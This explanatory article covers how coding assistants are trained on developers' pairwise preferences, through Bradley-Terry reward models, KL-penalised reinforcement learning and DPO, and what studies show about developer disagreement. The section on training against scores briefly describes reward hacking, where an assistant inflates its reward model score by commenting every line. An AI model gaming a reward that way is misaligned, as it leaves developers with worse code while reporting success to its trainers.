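# Training language models on the combined preferences of many developers

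## From one person's choice to a population's preferences

A coding assistant is a language model that writes, completes or edits code at a developer's request. Its makers first train it on large amounts of text and code, then adjust it with feedback from people. For much of that feedback, a developer compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Such a judgment is a developer preference, whether the developer states it or shows it by behaviour, and developers often disagree. A general preference model uses many of these judgments to predict which answer a population of developers, rather than one person, would prefer. Its predictions can then guide the assistant's training.

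Suppose a developer asks for a Python function that reads a file of orders and returns the total for each customer. One answer is a single eight-line function with no comments. Another uses three small functions, each with a few lines of documentation. Both return the right totals. A developer who needs the totals once, this afternoon, will probably choose the short answer. One who expects colleagues to maintain the code for years may well choose the longer one, and a third may find short code easier to read. Competent developers can therefore disagree without any of them making an error.

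*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,944 real pairs of Python solutions that solve the same problem but differ in commenting, modularity (the division of code into separate functions), readability or computational complexity. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale with no neutral option. One pair was two versions of a function that generates Fibonacci numbers. One expert gave the heavily commented version the strongest possible rating, and the other two preferred the sparse one.

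### From demonstrations to preference pairs

The standard method for training on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a family of models built on GPT-3. Those models are long out of date, but explanations of preference training still usually start with the same sequence of steps.

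The process begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample requests and the model trains to imitate them. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, and the resulting dataset had roughly 13,000 training prompts. Imitation is limited because the dataset contains only good answers, with no worse ones for comparison.

In the next step, the fine-tuned model produces several outputs for the same request and people say which they prefer. Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for one request, with one marked as preferred. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine outputs at a time, because ranking four outputs yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36. Comparisons are also easier to obtain than demonstrations. Most developers can tell which of two functions they would rather have in their project, but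 few could write a complete rule for what makes a function good.

### Turning comparisons into scores

People cannot compare every output that an assistant produces during training, so a reward model gives each output a single number meant to reflect how good people would find it. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from the fine-tuned language model by replacing its final layer so that it returned one number instead of text.

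Nobody in the data ever supplied such a number, only choices. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It assumes that the chance of preferring output A to output B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. To fit the scores, training minimises a loss for each preference pair, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

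$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model currently scores the two answers about customer orders at 1.0 for the short function and 0.4 for the documented version. The difference of 0.6 gives a predicted probability of about 0.65 that a developer prefers the short function. The loss is about 0.44 if the developer chose the short function and about 1.04 if they chose the documented version, which had a predicted probability of only about 0.35. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss over all pairs. If the only data were the choices of 100 developers, 65 of whom chose the short function, the total would be smallest when the predicted probability is exactly 0.65, which means a score gap of $\ln(65/35)$, or about 0.62.

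*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the difference between the two scores affects the prediction, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 1.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the comparisons don't show that a 1.0 on one request is better than a 0.4 on another. Alternatives to Bradley-Terry exist, but it remains the most common basis for reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

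### Training the assistant against the scores

In the last step, the assistant (technical papers call it the policy) answers requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without further safeguards, this procedure tends to go wrong because the reward model was trained on comparisons between outputs of a particular kind, and its scores are less trustworthy for outputs unlike those. If the reward model has learned to score commented code highly, for instance, the assistant can raise its score by commenting every line. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

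The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. The assistant, $\pi$, trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become since the start and averages this over the answers that the assistant now gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drift. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the penalty keeps the assistant near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it also preserves variety, since without it the assistant may collapse onto a single high-scoring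 answer.

How much variety survives depends on $\beta$, and the arithmetic is worth doing. The best possible solution to the problem above has a known form: each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the assistant started out equally likely to write the short function and the documented one, with scores of 1.0 and 0.4. With $\beta = 1$ it ends up writing the short one about 65 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ the figure is 99.8 percent. A population split of less than two to one has turned into an assistant that almost never writes the version a third of developers wanted. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn about this amplification in general terms: errors that look minor in the reward model can become large once an assistant trains against it. (They write the weight on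 the penalty as $\beta^{-1}$, so a large $\beta$ in their notation means a weak penalty.)

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. It inverts the formula that gives the best assistant for a set of rewards, so that the rewards can be recovered from the assistant. An answer's implied reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed from the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that request and so cancels in any comparison. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the assistant itself, which can be trained directly on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The drift penalty remains implicit in this loss, which measures every probability against the starting model. DPO also keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so any flaws in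 that assumption also affect DPO. Another limitation is that DPO controls only the relation between the two answers in a pair. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three possible answers at starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and one recorded preference for the first over the second. The DPO loss can reach zero with the probabilities at 0.2, 0 and 0.8, even though the preferred answer has become less likely.

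### What pooling assumes

The formulas above contain no term for the person who made the choice. The simplest way to build a general preference model is to fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons together, with no record of who made them. This is called a pooled reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that it assumes annotators are interchangeable and that, where they conflict, their choices are noisy observations of one underlying truth.

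In the earlier example, 65 of 100 developers chose the short function. Perhaps all 100 think it slightly better, and each would choose it about 65 times in 100, depending on attention and mood. Or perhaps 65 of them would choose it every time and the other 35 never would. The pooled data and the fitted gap of 0.62 are the same in both cases. But in the first case, the 35 dissenting votes are noise, and an assistant that always writes the short function suits everybody. In the second, that assistant gives 35 people code they like less on every request of this kind.

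Asking the same developers again would separate the two cases, but preference datasets rarely allow this. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeler because of cost, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that multiple labels would have helped find where labelers disagree. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that few datasets have several people judge the same pair and keep each person's label. There is also a theoretical obstacle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result that when annotators are of different types, pairwise choices alone are not enough to determine the distribution of preferences among them, and rankings of three or more outputs are necessary.

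### Mistakes, situations and tastes

Disagreement between developers has at least three sources, and they call for different remedies.

Some of the disagreement comes from plain mistakes. A developer misses an off-by-one error, misreads the request, or clicks through the last twenty comparisons of a long session without much thought. The noise assumption is about right for these mistakes. Collecting more labels per pair will average them out, and giving less weight to careless raters will also reduce their effect. CrowdBT, an established variant of Bradley-Terry, does the latter by estimating each annotator's reliability along with the scores. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses it as a baseline. CrowdBT is poorly suited to disagreement that doesn't come from mistakes, because it treats reliability as agreement with a score that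 everyone supposedly shares. A developer who steadily prefers documented code in a population that mostly does not can therefore look unreliable and lose influence.

Two developers may also want different code because their situations differ. One may be writing a throwaway script and the other a payment system, or their languages and codebases may have different conventions. If they swapped projects, their preferences might flip. Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 working developers, who confirmed that company and project requirements influence all four of the properties in the study. In one of the study's comparisons, experts chose between two ways to compute a greatest common divisor, one less efficient than the other. One expert leaned towards the efficient version because the other would waste time on a large input, while the other two preferred the less efficient code. More votes would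 not settle this disagreement, because the task description did not specify whether the project's inputs would be large. The remedy is to give the model the missing context, from the request, the surrounding code or the project's written rules, or to have the assistant ask for it.

If two developers have the same task, codebase and information, and have both read the code properly, any remaining disagreement is a matter of taste. More labels or context will not remove it. Somebody has to decide whether to follow the majority, look for a compromise, or give different developers different code. Anyone who trains a reward model on pooled preferences also makes this decision, perhaps without noticing, because the loss function implicitly applies a voting rule.

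The best evidence on how common each of the three causes is comes from ordinary chat. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted samples of conflicting judgments from two datasets of general requests by cause, allowing several causes per case. Errors in a response, which one annotator may overlook or take more seriously than another, played a part in 14 percent of cases in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. Unclear requests played a part in 20 and 22 percent, and differences over how long an answer should be in 38 and 44 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference and not annotator error. The proportions for code could well differ, since more of what matters in code can be checked. The percentages are also imprecise, because three of the researchers labelled the same cases independently and agreed only moderately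 on the causes (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### Three different aims

A team that collects developer preferences may want any of three things from them, and success at one does not bring the others along.

The most modest aim is to predict the population's choices. If 65 percent of developers would choose the short function, a good general preference model gives that choice a probability of 0.65, including for pairs it has never seen and developers who contributed no data. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of new people. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained the models on four groups at a time and checked them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4 percent of choices correctly for people in the training groups and 69.6 percent for those left out. The drop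 is small, but all the labelers had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how well, for example, a model trained on web developers would predict the choices of firmware developers.

Serving each developer is a different goal from predicting how many prefer an answer. Correctly predicting that 35 percent of people dislike an answer doesn't help those people if the assistant gives it to them anyway. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that no system can align with everyone's preferences at once, and that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target where people disagree. They suggested models that can be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups.

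Some standards do not depend on preference. Suppose 80 of 100 developers prefer a database query that pastes the user's input straight into the command, because the code is shorter. The general preference model should predict an 80 percent preference for that code, but an assistant should not write it, because it is open to SQL injection, an attack in which the input itself contains database commands. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that an assistant should understand common programming mistakes but not reproduce them, even if good code is rare in its training data. For correctness, at least, running the code against a test suite often gives a better signal than anyone's opinion. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, treats reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from checks like these, as a distinct training method.

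Yin and colleagues divide preferences about code into those with a verifiable best answer and those without. The first group includes correctness, security and "code smells" (signs of poor design), for which they expect supervised fine-tuning to be enough. The second includes efficiency, complexity and conciseness, where they expect DPO after fine-tuning to help. Their experiments on six tasks supported both expectations. Efficiency is in the second group, even though running time can be measured, because nobody can be sure that the fastest known solution is the fastest possible. That is a gap in knowledge, whereas the question of how many comments a function should have may have no right answer.

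## What developers choose when asked, and how far they disagree

Zhang and colleagues based their breakdown of why people disagree on ordinary chat. The evidence for code comes from a handful of studies in which developers compared two programs or judged comments on them. Some studies collected thousands of quick choices, and others had a few developers spend several minutes on each pair. A study can measure disagreement only if several people judge the same pair, and the study with the most votes was not set up that way.

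### Votes cast in the editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of the same name for Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor. It works like ordinary autocomplete but shows two completions from different language models, one above the other. The developer presses tab to accept the top one or shift+tab to accept the bottom one, or ignores both and keeps typing. Each acceptance counts as a vote for the model that wrote the code. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

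The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions in that time, or about 390 for every vote. The votes cover a small part of what the developers saw and leave out every case when a developer wanted neither completion. The users were also volunteers who found the extension through open-source communities or the editor's extension store and got free access to the models in return.

Speed could easily distort such votes. If a fast model's completion appeared first, developers might accept it before the other one arrived, so the extension waits until both are ready. That makes every pair as slow as its slower model, and the longer developers had to wait, the less likely they were to accept either completion. Chi and colleagues therefore estimated each pair's waiting time from past data and chose fast pairs more often, while still giving slow pairs some chance of appearing. This cut the median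 wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds, but fast pairs are over-represented in the sample as a result.

Position is a bigger problem, because users who voted chose the top completion 86 percent of the time. Chi and colleagues doubt that this was a reflex, since the median time before accepting a completion was 6 seconds for the top one, compared with 9 seconds for the bottom one. Perhaps many developers read the top completion, found it good enough and never seriously considered the other. The extension puts the two completions in random order, so each model benefits from the top position about half the time and the ranking stays fair.

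Random order does not make the individual votes more informative, however. Suppose that 72 percent of votes go to the top completion whatever it contains, and that the other 28 percent come from real comparisons, split equally between the top and bottom positions. The top completion then receives 72 + 14 = 86 percent of votes, as observed. The Bradley-Terry scores that Chi and colleagues fitted to the votes range from 0.07 for the strongest model to −0.15 for the weakest, which implies that the strongest would beat the weakest only 55 percent of the time. Under the assumed split, it would win about 70 percent of the real comparisons between them. The true mixture is unknown, but a preference model trained on these votes would have to learn a fairly clear preference from data that look almost random.

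Chi and colleagues compared their ranking of the ten models with existing ones, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The highest correlation, 0.62, was with the ranking for coding questions on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to their own questions. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's general ranking was 0.48. Correlations with three static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with automatic scoring, ranged from −0.15 to 0.10. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten models, and even 0.62 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (about 0.65). Still, static benchmarks seem to be a poor guide to which completions developers accept. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of work involved. Only 18 percent of their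 data concerned algorithm design, the main subject of coding benchmarks, and much of the rest was web interfaces, server code and data processing.

The kind of task also changed which models won. Chi and colleagues split the votes in several ways and counted how many of the models' head-to-head win rates moved by more than 16.6 percentage points. The share was 31 percent between algorithm problems and frontend or backend work, 18 percent between long and short files, and about 7 percent between Python and all other languages. They suggest that some models were trained on too many competition-style problems, whereas programming languages are similar enough for skill in one to carry over to another.

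Part of this contrast may be chance. The language comparison uses all the votes, but the algorithm problems make up less than a fifth of them. That leaves about 46 votes for an average pair of models, and win rates based on so few votes vary a good deal. The comparison of long and short files used slices of about the same size (the top and bottom fifths) and produced far fewer shifts, so the effect of task is probably real. But an effect on how often models win doesn't show that frontend developers have different tastes from people who write algorithms, because the models may simply be better at different things.

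Such votes have two further limits as data for a general preference model. The average user cast seven votes, but Chi and colleagues report the number of votes for each model and over time, not for each user, so a small group of enthusiasts could have cast most of them. Also, each pair of completions came from one developer's file at one moment, and only that developer voted on it, so the 11,604 votes do not directly measure disagreement between developers.

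### Three developers on every pair

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built CodePrefBench, a benchmark for testing preference models. They had 18 software developers label it, and collected three labels for each pair of code samples. Nearly all the developers had more than two years of programming experience. A label took 7.8 minutes on average, while the median vote in Copilot Arena took 7 seconds. At California's minimum wage, three labels for one pair would cost about $6.10. The next section covers the preference models they trained.

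For the part of the benchmark about developers' preferences, Liu and colleagues had a language model write eight solutions to each of 309 programming tasks, then kept the two whose text differed most. Developers chose the solution they would use, or skipped the pair if they considered it a tie. Only 145 pairs, or 47 percent, had no conflicting preferences.

The other 53 percent includes ties as well as disagreements. Some of the agreement in the 47 percent could be due to chance, since three people flipping coins would all agree on a quarter of the pairs. The benchmark leaves out the contested pairs, so a preference model can score well on it without having to recognise a pair on which developers split 65 to 35. Even the uncontested pairs were hard to predict. The best language model that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 picked the developers' choice 72 percent of the time.

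The rest of CodePrefBench has answers that do not depend on opinion. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect program (judged by running tests), a fast and a slow one (by counting processor instructions), or a secure and a vulnerable one (by automatic security analysis). Liu and colleagues took the majority vote of three developers and counted a tie as half a point. The last column, calculated from their published scores, shows how often the majority was right when it picked a side.

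| Property | Majority-vote accuracy | Pairs left tied | Correct when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | about 19% | about 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | about 11% | about 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 73.9% | about 87% |

The security score is low mainly because developers saw no difference in security between the two programs in most cases. They rarely preferred the vulnerable one. Liu and colleagues suggest that generalist programmers may lack the specialised knowledge to judge security. Developers chose the wrong program most often when judging efficiency, in roughly two of every nine pairs where they preferred one program.

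The developers' confidence ratings would not have revealed these errors. No developer reported low confidence on any of the three properties. They reported very high confidence more often for security (19 percent) than for efficiency (11 percent), although their accuracy was lower on security.

### What counts as agreement

The coin-flip comparison points to a general difficulty with agreement figures. Raw agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label, and it can be high for uninteresting reasons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that one would expect if each person kept their usual mix of labels but assigned them at random:

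$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two developers might each judge 100 pairs like the one about customer orders, with a short version and a documented version of the same function, and agree on 76. If each chooses the documented version half the time, they would agree on 50 pairs by chance, and kappa is (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.52. If each chooses it 85 times out of 100, they would agree on 74.5 by chance (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745), and kappa drops to 0.06. In the second case, both generally prefer documentation but hardly agree on which pairs are the exceptions.

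Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose. A company choosing a single default for comments needs to know that both developers usually favour documentation, which the raw figure reflects. Someone training a preference model to tell one pair from another needs the agreement beyond chance, because a model that always predicted "documented" would already be right about 85 percent of the time for each developer.

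The number of labels also affects how much agreement to expect by chance. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had two software engineers and a technical director, all from their own company, classify 60 comments that an AI code reviewer had written about proposed changes. The experts labeled each comment as identifying a known bug in the change, making some other valid suggestion, or being noise. Raw agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. If the three labels were used equally often, chance agreement would be one third, and these figures would correspond to kappas of about 0.2 and 0.6. The actual kappas depend on how often each expert used each label.

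These are classifications of comments rather than preferences between two programs, and they come from three people judging the output of one system. They are still useful because much of the task was factual. The experts had a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and only had to say whether a comment was about that bug and, if not, whether it was worth reading. If experienced engineers differ this much even with that information, we shouldn't expect them to agree almost unanimously on which of two working functions they prefer.

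### Comments divide experts most

The most direct evidence on disagreement about style comes from the Python pairs of Mokhova and colleagues. The 73 experts who rated them had computer science degrees and a background in software engineering. To qualify, they had to judge eight test pairs without a mistake, for instance by identifying which version had more comments. They rated each pair from 0 to 5, with the strongest preferences at the two ends.

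Mokhova and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance between two experts' ratings of the same pair. It was largest for commenting, at 1.93 points, followed by modularity (1.81), computational complexity (1.67) and readability (1.49). Two people picking uniformly at random from the six possible ratings would differ by 1.94 points on average, so one expert's rating of a pair on commenting seems to be very little help in predicting another's.

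Distance also depends on how extreme people's ratings are. If every expert gave only the two mildest ratings, 2 and 3, they could never be more than one point apart, even if they disagreed about half the pairs. The smaller distance for readability could therefore mean more agreement or just more cautious ratings. A version of kappa for ordered scales would help to separate the two. Mokhova and colleagues avoided agreement measures of this kind because, they argue, a subjective choice has no gold standard. But kappa does not need a correct answer, because it measures only whether two people agree more than their rating habits would produce by chance. That is useful to know about subjective choices too.

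The results also depend on how the researchers made the pairs, and different pairs could change the order of the four properties. For commenting, they took sparsely commented code from existing datasets and had a language model write a heavily commented version, which they then checked by hand. In the Fibonacci example, the added comments explain nearly every step, including a note that the base case applies "if n is 1". An expert who rejects this version may like comments in general but object to these. For readability, the researchers chose pairs in which the more readable version was also less complex by their own metric, so fewer experts had a reason to pick the other.

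The experts' written reasons partly explain their ratings, but the researchers asked for reasons only when an expert had a slight preference. They collected them for 514 items from 26 experts. In one pair, both programs find the longest common subsequence of two strings. The first uses a simple recursion whose running time grows exponentially, and the second stores intermediate results and is far faster. The instructions described the difference as one of computational complexity. One expert strongly preferred the fast program, and another slightly preferred it because the recursion would take too much computation. The third slightly preferred the slow program because its comments were more precise, and considered its greater complexity acceptable in a known, well-commented algorithm.

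The third expert and the others gave different weight to different properties of the same code, rather than disagreeing about complexity. This will be common in real use, where two answers seldom differ in just one respect, so the label on a pair does not show which property decided the choice.

Other problems, like the greatest common divisor one, did not specify how large the inputs would be, and the experts seem to have imagined different uses. On a sorting problem, two experts favoured bubble sort, which is simple but slow on long lists, while the third slightly preferred merge sort because it would cope better with larger lists in daily work. On a problem about packing the most valuable items into a limited capacity, two experts leaned towards the simple method, and the other chose the faster one because the simple method becomes impractical as the number of items grows.

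### Models with the right average and the wrong cases

Language models could stand in for developers, whose labels are slow to collect, but the models' stated preferences do not always match the code they choose. Mokhova and colleagues tested 13 models from 2025 and earlier. They asked each model to choose first between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then between two pieces of code that fitted the descriptions. GPT-5 mini chose the code that matched its stated preference only 25 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, matched in 90 percent of cases, but only because it kept choosing the option in the same position, even when the researchers swapped the order.

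Five of the models then rated the whole dataset on the experts' six-point scale, and most kept to the ends of the scale. GPT-5 mini came closest to the experts in its overall mix of ratings, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.12 (a measure of the difference between two distributions, zero when they are identical). It did much worse on individual pairs, where its rating was 1.85 points from the experts' average, further than two experts typically were from each other.

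A general preference model can match developers' overall proportions across a dataset and still be wrong about individual pairs. Suppose developers choose the short version in 65 percent of all pairs. A model that picks the short version at random 65 percent of the time matches that total, but its picks are unrelated to what developers chose in any particular pair. Evaluators therefore have to check predictions pair by pair, preferably on pairs with several labels, so that they can compare a prediction of 0.65 with an actual split.

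Mokhova and colleagues also examined 20 pairs on which at least one expert disagreed with GPT-5 mini about complexity, and found that the model and some of the experts made some of the same assumptions about context that the problem did not give. They judge the model's reasoning brittle in other cases, including the pair of sorting programs, where it strongly preferred the bubble sort. Its explanation cited a real inefficiency in the merge sort, which repeatedly removes the first item of a Python list. This is slow because Python has to shift all the remaining items, but it would rarely make the merge sort slower than bubble sort on a long list. Two of the three experts had also leaned towards the bubble sort, so scoring the model against their majority would have counted its choice as correct.

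### When developers can run the code

Most of the judgments so far came from people reading source code. Some of CodePrefBench's developers mentioned testing programs by hand, but developers who only read a program have to work out what it does in their heads, and may reach different conclusions. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) removed some of this guesswork by building a website that runs the programs. A user makes a request, two anonymous models answer, and the site shows the results of both programs side by side. The user can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code before voting for one answer, a tie, or "both bad". As in Copilot Arena, neither result appears until both are ready.

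The site collected about 14,000 conversations in five months from more than 500 internet addresses. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which the code had run. Some votes came from 15 volunteer experts they had recruited and given guidelines, and the rest came from the public. One example is a request for a photo gallery. Both programs look reasonable as code, but when they run, one shows a working grid of images and the other clearly falls short.

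Zhuo and colleagues also had 15 language models predict the votes, with and without the programs' output, which included text logs and screenshots. Thirteen of the models were more accurate with the output. GPT-4o, for example, went from 54.6 to 63.8 percent on a three-way choice between the two answers and a tie. The gains were largest for diagrams and games, which produce visual results, and smaller for algorithmic problems. The other two models, both from one family, got worse by about 8 and 10 points, apparently because they handled the output badly.

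This is indirect evidence about people. The models' predictions unsurprisingly improved when they were shown the programs' output, since the voters had already seen the programs run. But the improvement suggests that part of what looks like a difference in preference is a difference in information. For example, two developers who both see that a program crashes will probably not argue about which program to use.

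Running the code might also increase disagreement, or shift it to other qualities. Developers who see a rendered web page may form opinions about colours and layout that nobody would form from the source. They may also pay less attention to qualities that are invisible when the program runs, such as how easy the code will be to change next year. A voter in BigCodeArena and a reviewer reading the same program could reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken. These are different preferences, so a training dataset that mixes them should record which kind each vote is.

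### Error, situation or taste

Disagreement about whether a program is correct seems to be mostly error. Tests can settle it, and when a majority of three developers preferred one program, they were right about 93 percent of the time. But more labels average out only independent mistakes, and most developers overlooked the same security flaws. Asking more people who cannot see a vulnerability would only increase confidence in the mistaken judgement that the two programs are tied. Several language models in Liu and colleagues' tests chose the secure program more than 95 percent of the time, so the differences were detectable, and a security analyser or a specialist is a better remedy than a larger vote.

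Developers in Copilot Arena tended to prefer the completion shown on top. A developer who accepts the first adequate suggestion may be using time sensibly, so this preference is not exactly a mistake. But it is not evidence of which code is better, so it acts as noise for a preference model.

Whether picking the slower of two programs is an error depends on what developers were asked. Liu and colleagues asked which program was more efficient, so a developer who picked the slower one was wrong. Mokhova and colleagues asked which program the expert would choose in daily work, and a developer who picked the slower one may have had short lists in mind. If the written reasons mention input size or how often the code will run, the choice more likely reflects the situation the developer was considering than an error.

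Disagreements about commenting and modularity are the most likely to be matters of taste, because the experts were furthest apart on them, both versions in each pair were meant to do the same thing, and no test could show that either side was wrong. This reading is provisional because the question asked about "daily work", so an expert whose team requires comments on every function may have reported the team's rule as a personal preference. With only one rating per expert, it is also impossible to tell a firm preference from a passing mood.

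Asking the same experts again some weeks later would help with both problems if each pair came with a description of the project. Researchers could repeat the description unchanged to see how much the experts' choices vary with passing moods, and change it to see how much those choices depend on the situation.

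## Training a preference model for code

Labels from developers are expensive. Liu and colleagues estimate that three labels on one pair cost $6.10, so labeling 60,000 pairs this way would cost about $366,000, and it would take about 23,400 hours. People who build preference models for code therefore get most of their training pairs from the history of software projects, language models acting as judges, or votes on programming websites. Each source records the judgment of people or models, and a preference model can only learn to predict the kind of judgment in its data.

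### Pairs from commits and from revised drafts

CodeFavor, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, was an early open method for training a code preference model. Both of its data sources rely on the assumption that code usually gets better when someone changes it.

The first source is commits, which are recorded changes to a project's code, usually with a short message explaining each change. Liu and colleagues started with 22,469 Python commits and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, explain each change and decide whether it clearly improved the code. If so, the model wrote a training example: an instruction that both versions could fulfill, a criterion on which the new version was better, and copies of the old and new code rewritten to make the difference clearer. About 92 percent of the commits passed, which gave 20,641 pairs.

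One accepted commit replaced text strings such as "application/pdf" with named constants, which the language model rated as more readable and easier to maintain. The model rejected another commit as too minor. That commit let a program keep running when an optional package was missing, and its developer presumably thought the change was worth making. A pair from this source therefore requires both a developer to make a change and the model to accept it, and the code in the pair is the model's rewrite of the developer's code.

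The second source uses language models instead of developers. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 50,661 programming instructions, and the 70B model reviewed the answers. It accepted 17.9 percent and revised the rest, producing 41,595 pairs in which the revision is labeled as preferred. In one pair, the small model counted words with a loop, and the larger one replaced the loop with a ready-made Python class because that was more concise and efficient. Many developers would agree with the change, but someone teaching beginners might prefer the loop. The prompt told the reviewing model to check correctness, efficiency, security and conciseness, and to ignore missing type hints, documentation and input checks, so the labels partly reflect the researchers' own view of what matters in code.

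This method works best when the reviewer is stronger than the writer. When the 8B model reviewed its own drafts, it accepted 27.2 percent of them, and a preference model trained on the resulting pairs averaged 68.2 percent accuracy on correctness, efficiency and security. Average accuracy rose to 75.3 percent when the 70B model reviewed the 8B model's drafts, and was 73.4 percent when the 70B model did both jobs. Liu and colleagues link the higher acceptance rates to earlier findings that language models favour their own output.

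### A criterion as part of the input

The reward models described so far score one output at a time, but CodeFavor takes two together. Its input is the instruction, code A, code B and a criterion, for example that the code should be concise and efficient.

The criterion can remove some apparent conflicts. In the earlier example about customer orders, one developer chose a short function and another chose a documented version. If the first pair comes with the criterion "as brief as possible" and the second with "easy for colleagues to maintain", the two choices no longer conflict, and a model can learn both. This works only if someone knows which criterion each developer had in mind. In CodeFavor's data, a language model wrote the criterion after seeing which version was supposed to be better.

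Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of model on this input. The classifier produces a single token, "A" or "B", and its decision is the more probable of the two. The text-generating model writes a short explanation before naming the better program, and a set of rules extracts its decision from the text. The classifier takes less compute to run because it produces only one token, while the text-generating model's explanations make its decisions easier to check.

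The classifier's probability is an estimate of how likely a version is to be the improved one. A general preference model should give 0.65 when 65 percent of developers prefer an answer. But each of the classifier's training pairs has a single verdict and no count of votes, so there is no reason to expect its 0.65 to match the share of developers who would choose that version.

Each pair also appears twice in the training data, once in each order. If the improved version always came second, a model could get every training pair right by answering "B" without reading the code. With both orders in the data, always answering "B" is right only half the time.

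### What CodeFavor's models learned

Liu and colleagues applied the recipe to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on the commits and another on the revised drafts, then averaged the two copies' weights. This raised the models' average accuracy on correctness, efficiency and security from between 60 and 71 percent to between 74 and 78 percent. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had produced the training labels, scored about the same (76 percent), but one of the classifiers costs about 34 times less to run.

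The trained models did worse on correctness than their averages, picking the correct program only 57 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 84.9 percent for the majority vote of three developers. Most of the training pairs came from a model that judged code by reading it, and that model was right only 56 percent of the time on these pairs.

Liu and colleagues also took classifiers trained on both data sources at once and tested them without a specific criterion. With the criterion left empty, average accuracy fell from 75.7 to 70.6 percent for the larger of two models and from 73.5 to 63.2 percent for the smaller. Accuracy on security fell most, from 91.8 to 73.9 percent in the smaller model. A general criterion lowered average accuracy by only one or two points. The high security scores thus depend partly on telling the model to look for security problems, which a developer asking for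 a quick script may not do.

Adding comments to the test programs lowered the two classifiers' accuracy in judging correctness by about 4 and 6 points. When the training data also had comments, average accuracy was still 4 to 5 points lower than with no comments at all. Liu and colleagues suggest that good-looking comments can make faulty code seem right. They therefore removed comments from the revised drafts before training.

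That is sensible for judging whether code works, but it is a drawback for predicting what developers prefer. The experts in the study by Mokhova and colleagues differed most on commenting, and two thirds of CodeFavor's training pairs contain no comments from which a model could learn about it.

### A larger recipe with five criteria

CodeFavor's training pairs were limited to short, self-contained programs. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) describes a much larger successor to this kind of work, with models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters built on Qwen3, a family of open language models. These models go back to scoring one output at a time. This makes ranking easier, since ten answers need only ten scores, which always give a consistent order. A model that reads pairs would need 45 comparisons to cover the same ten answers, and it could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

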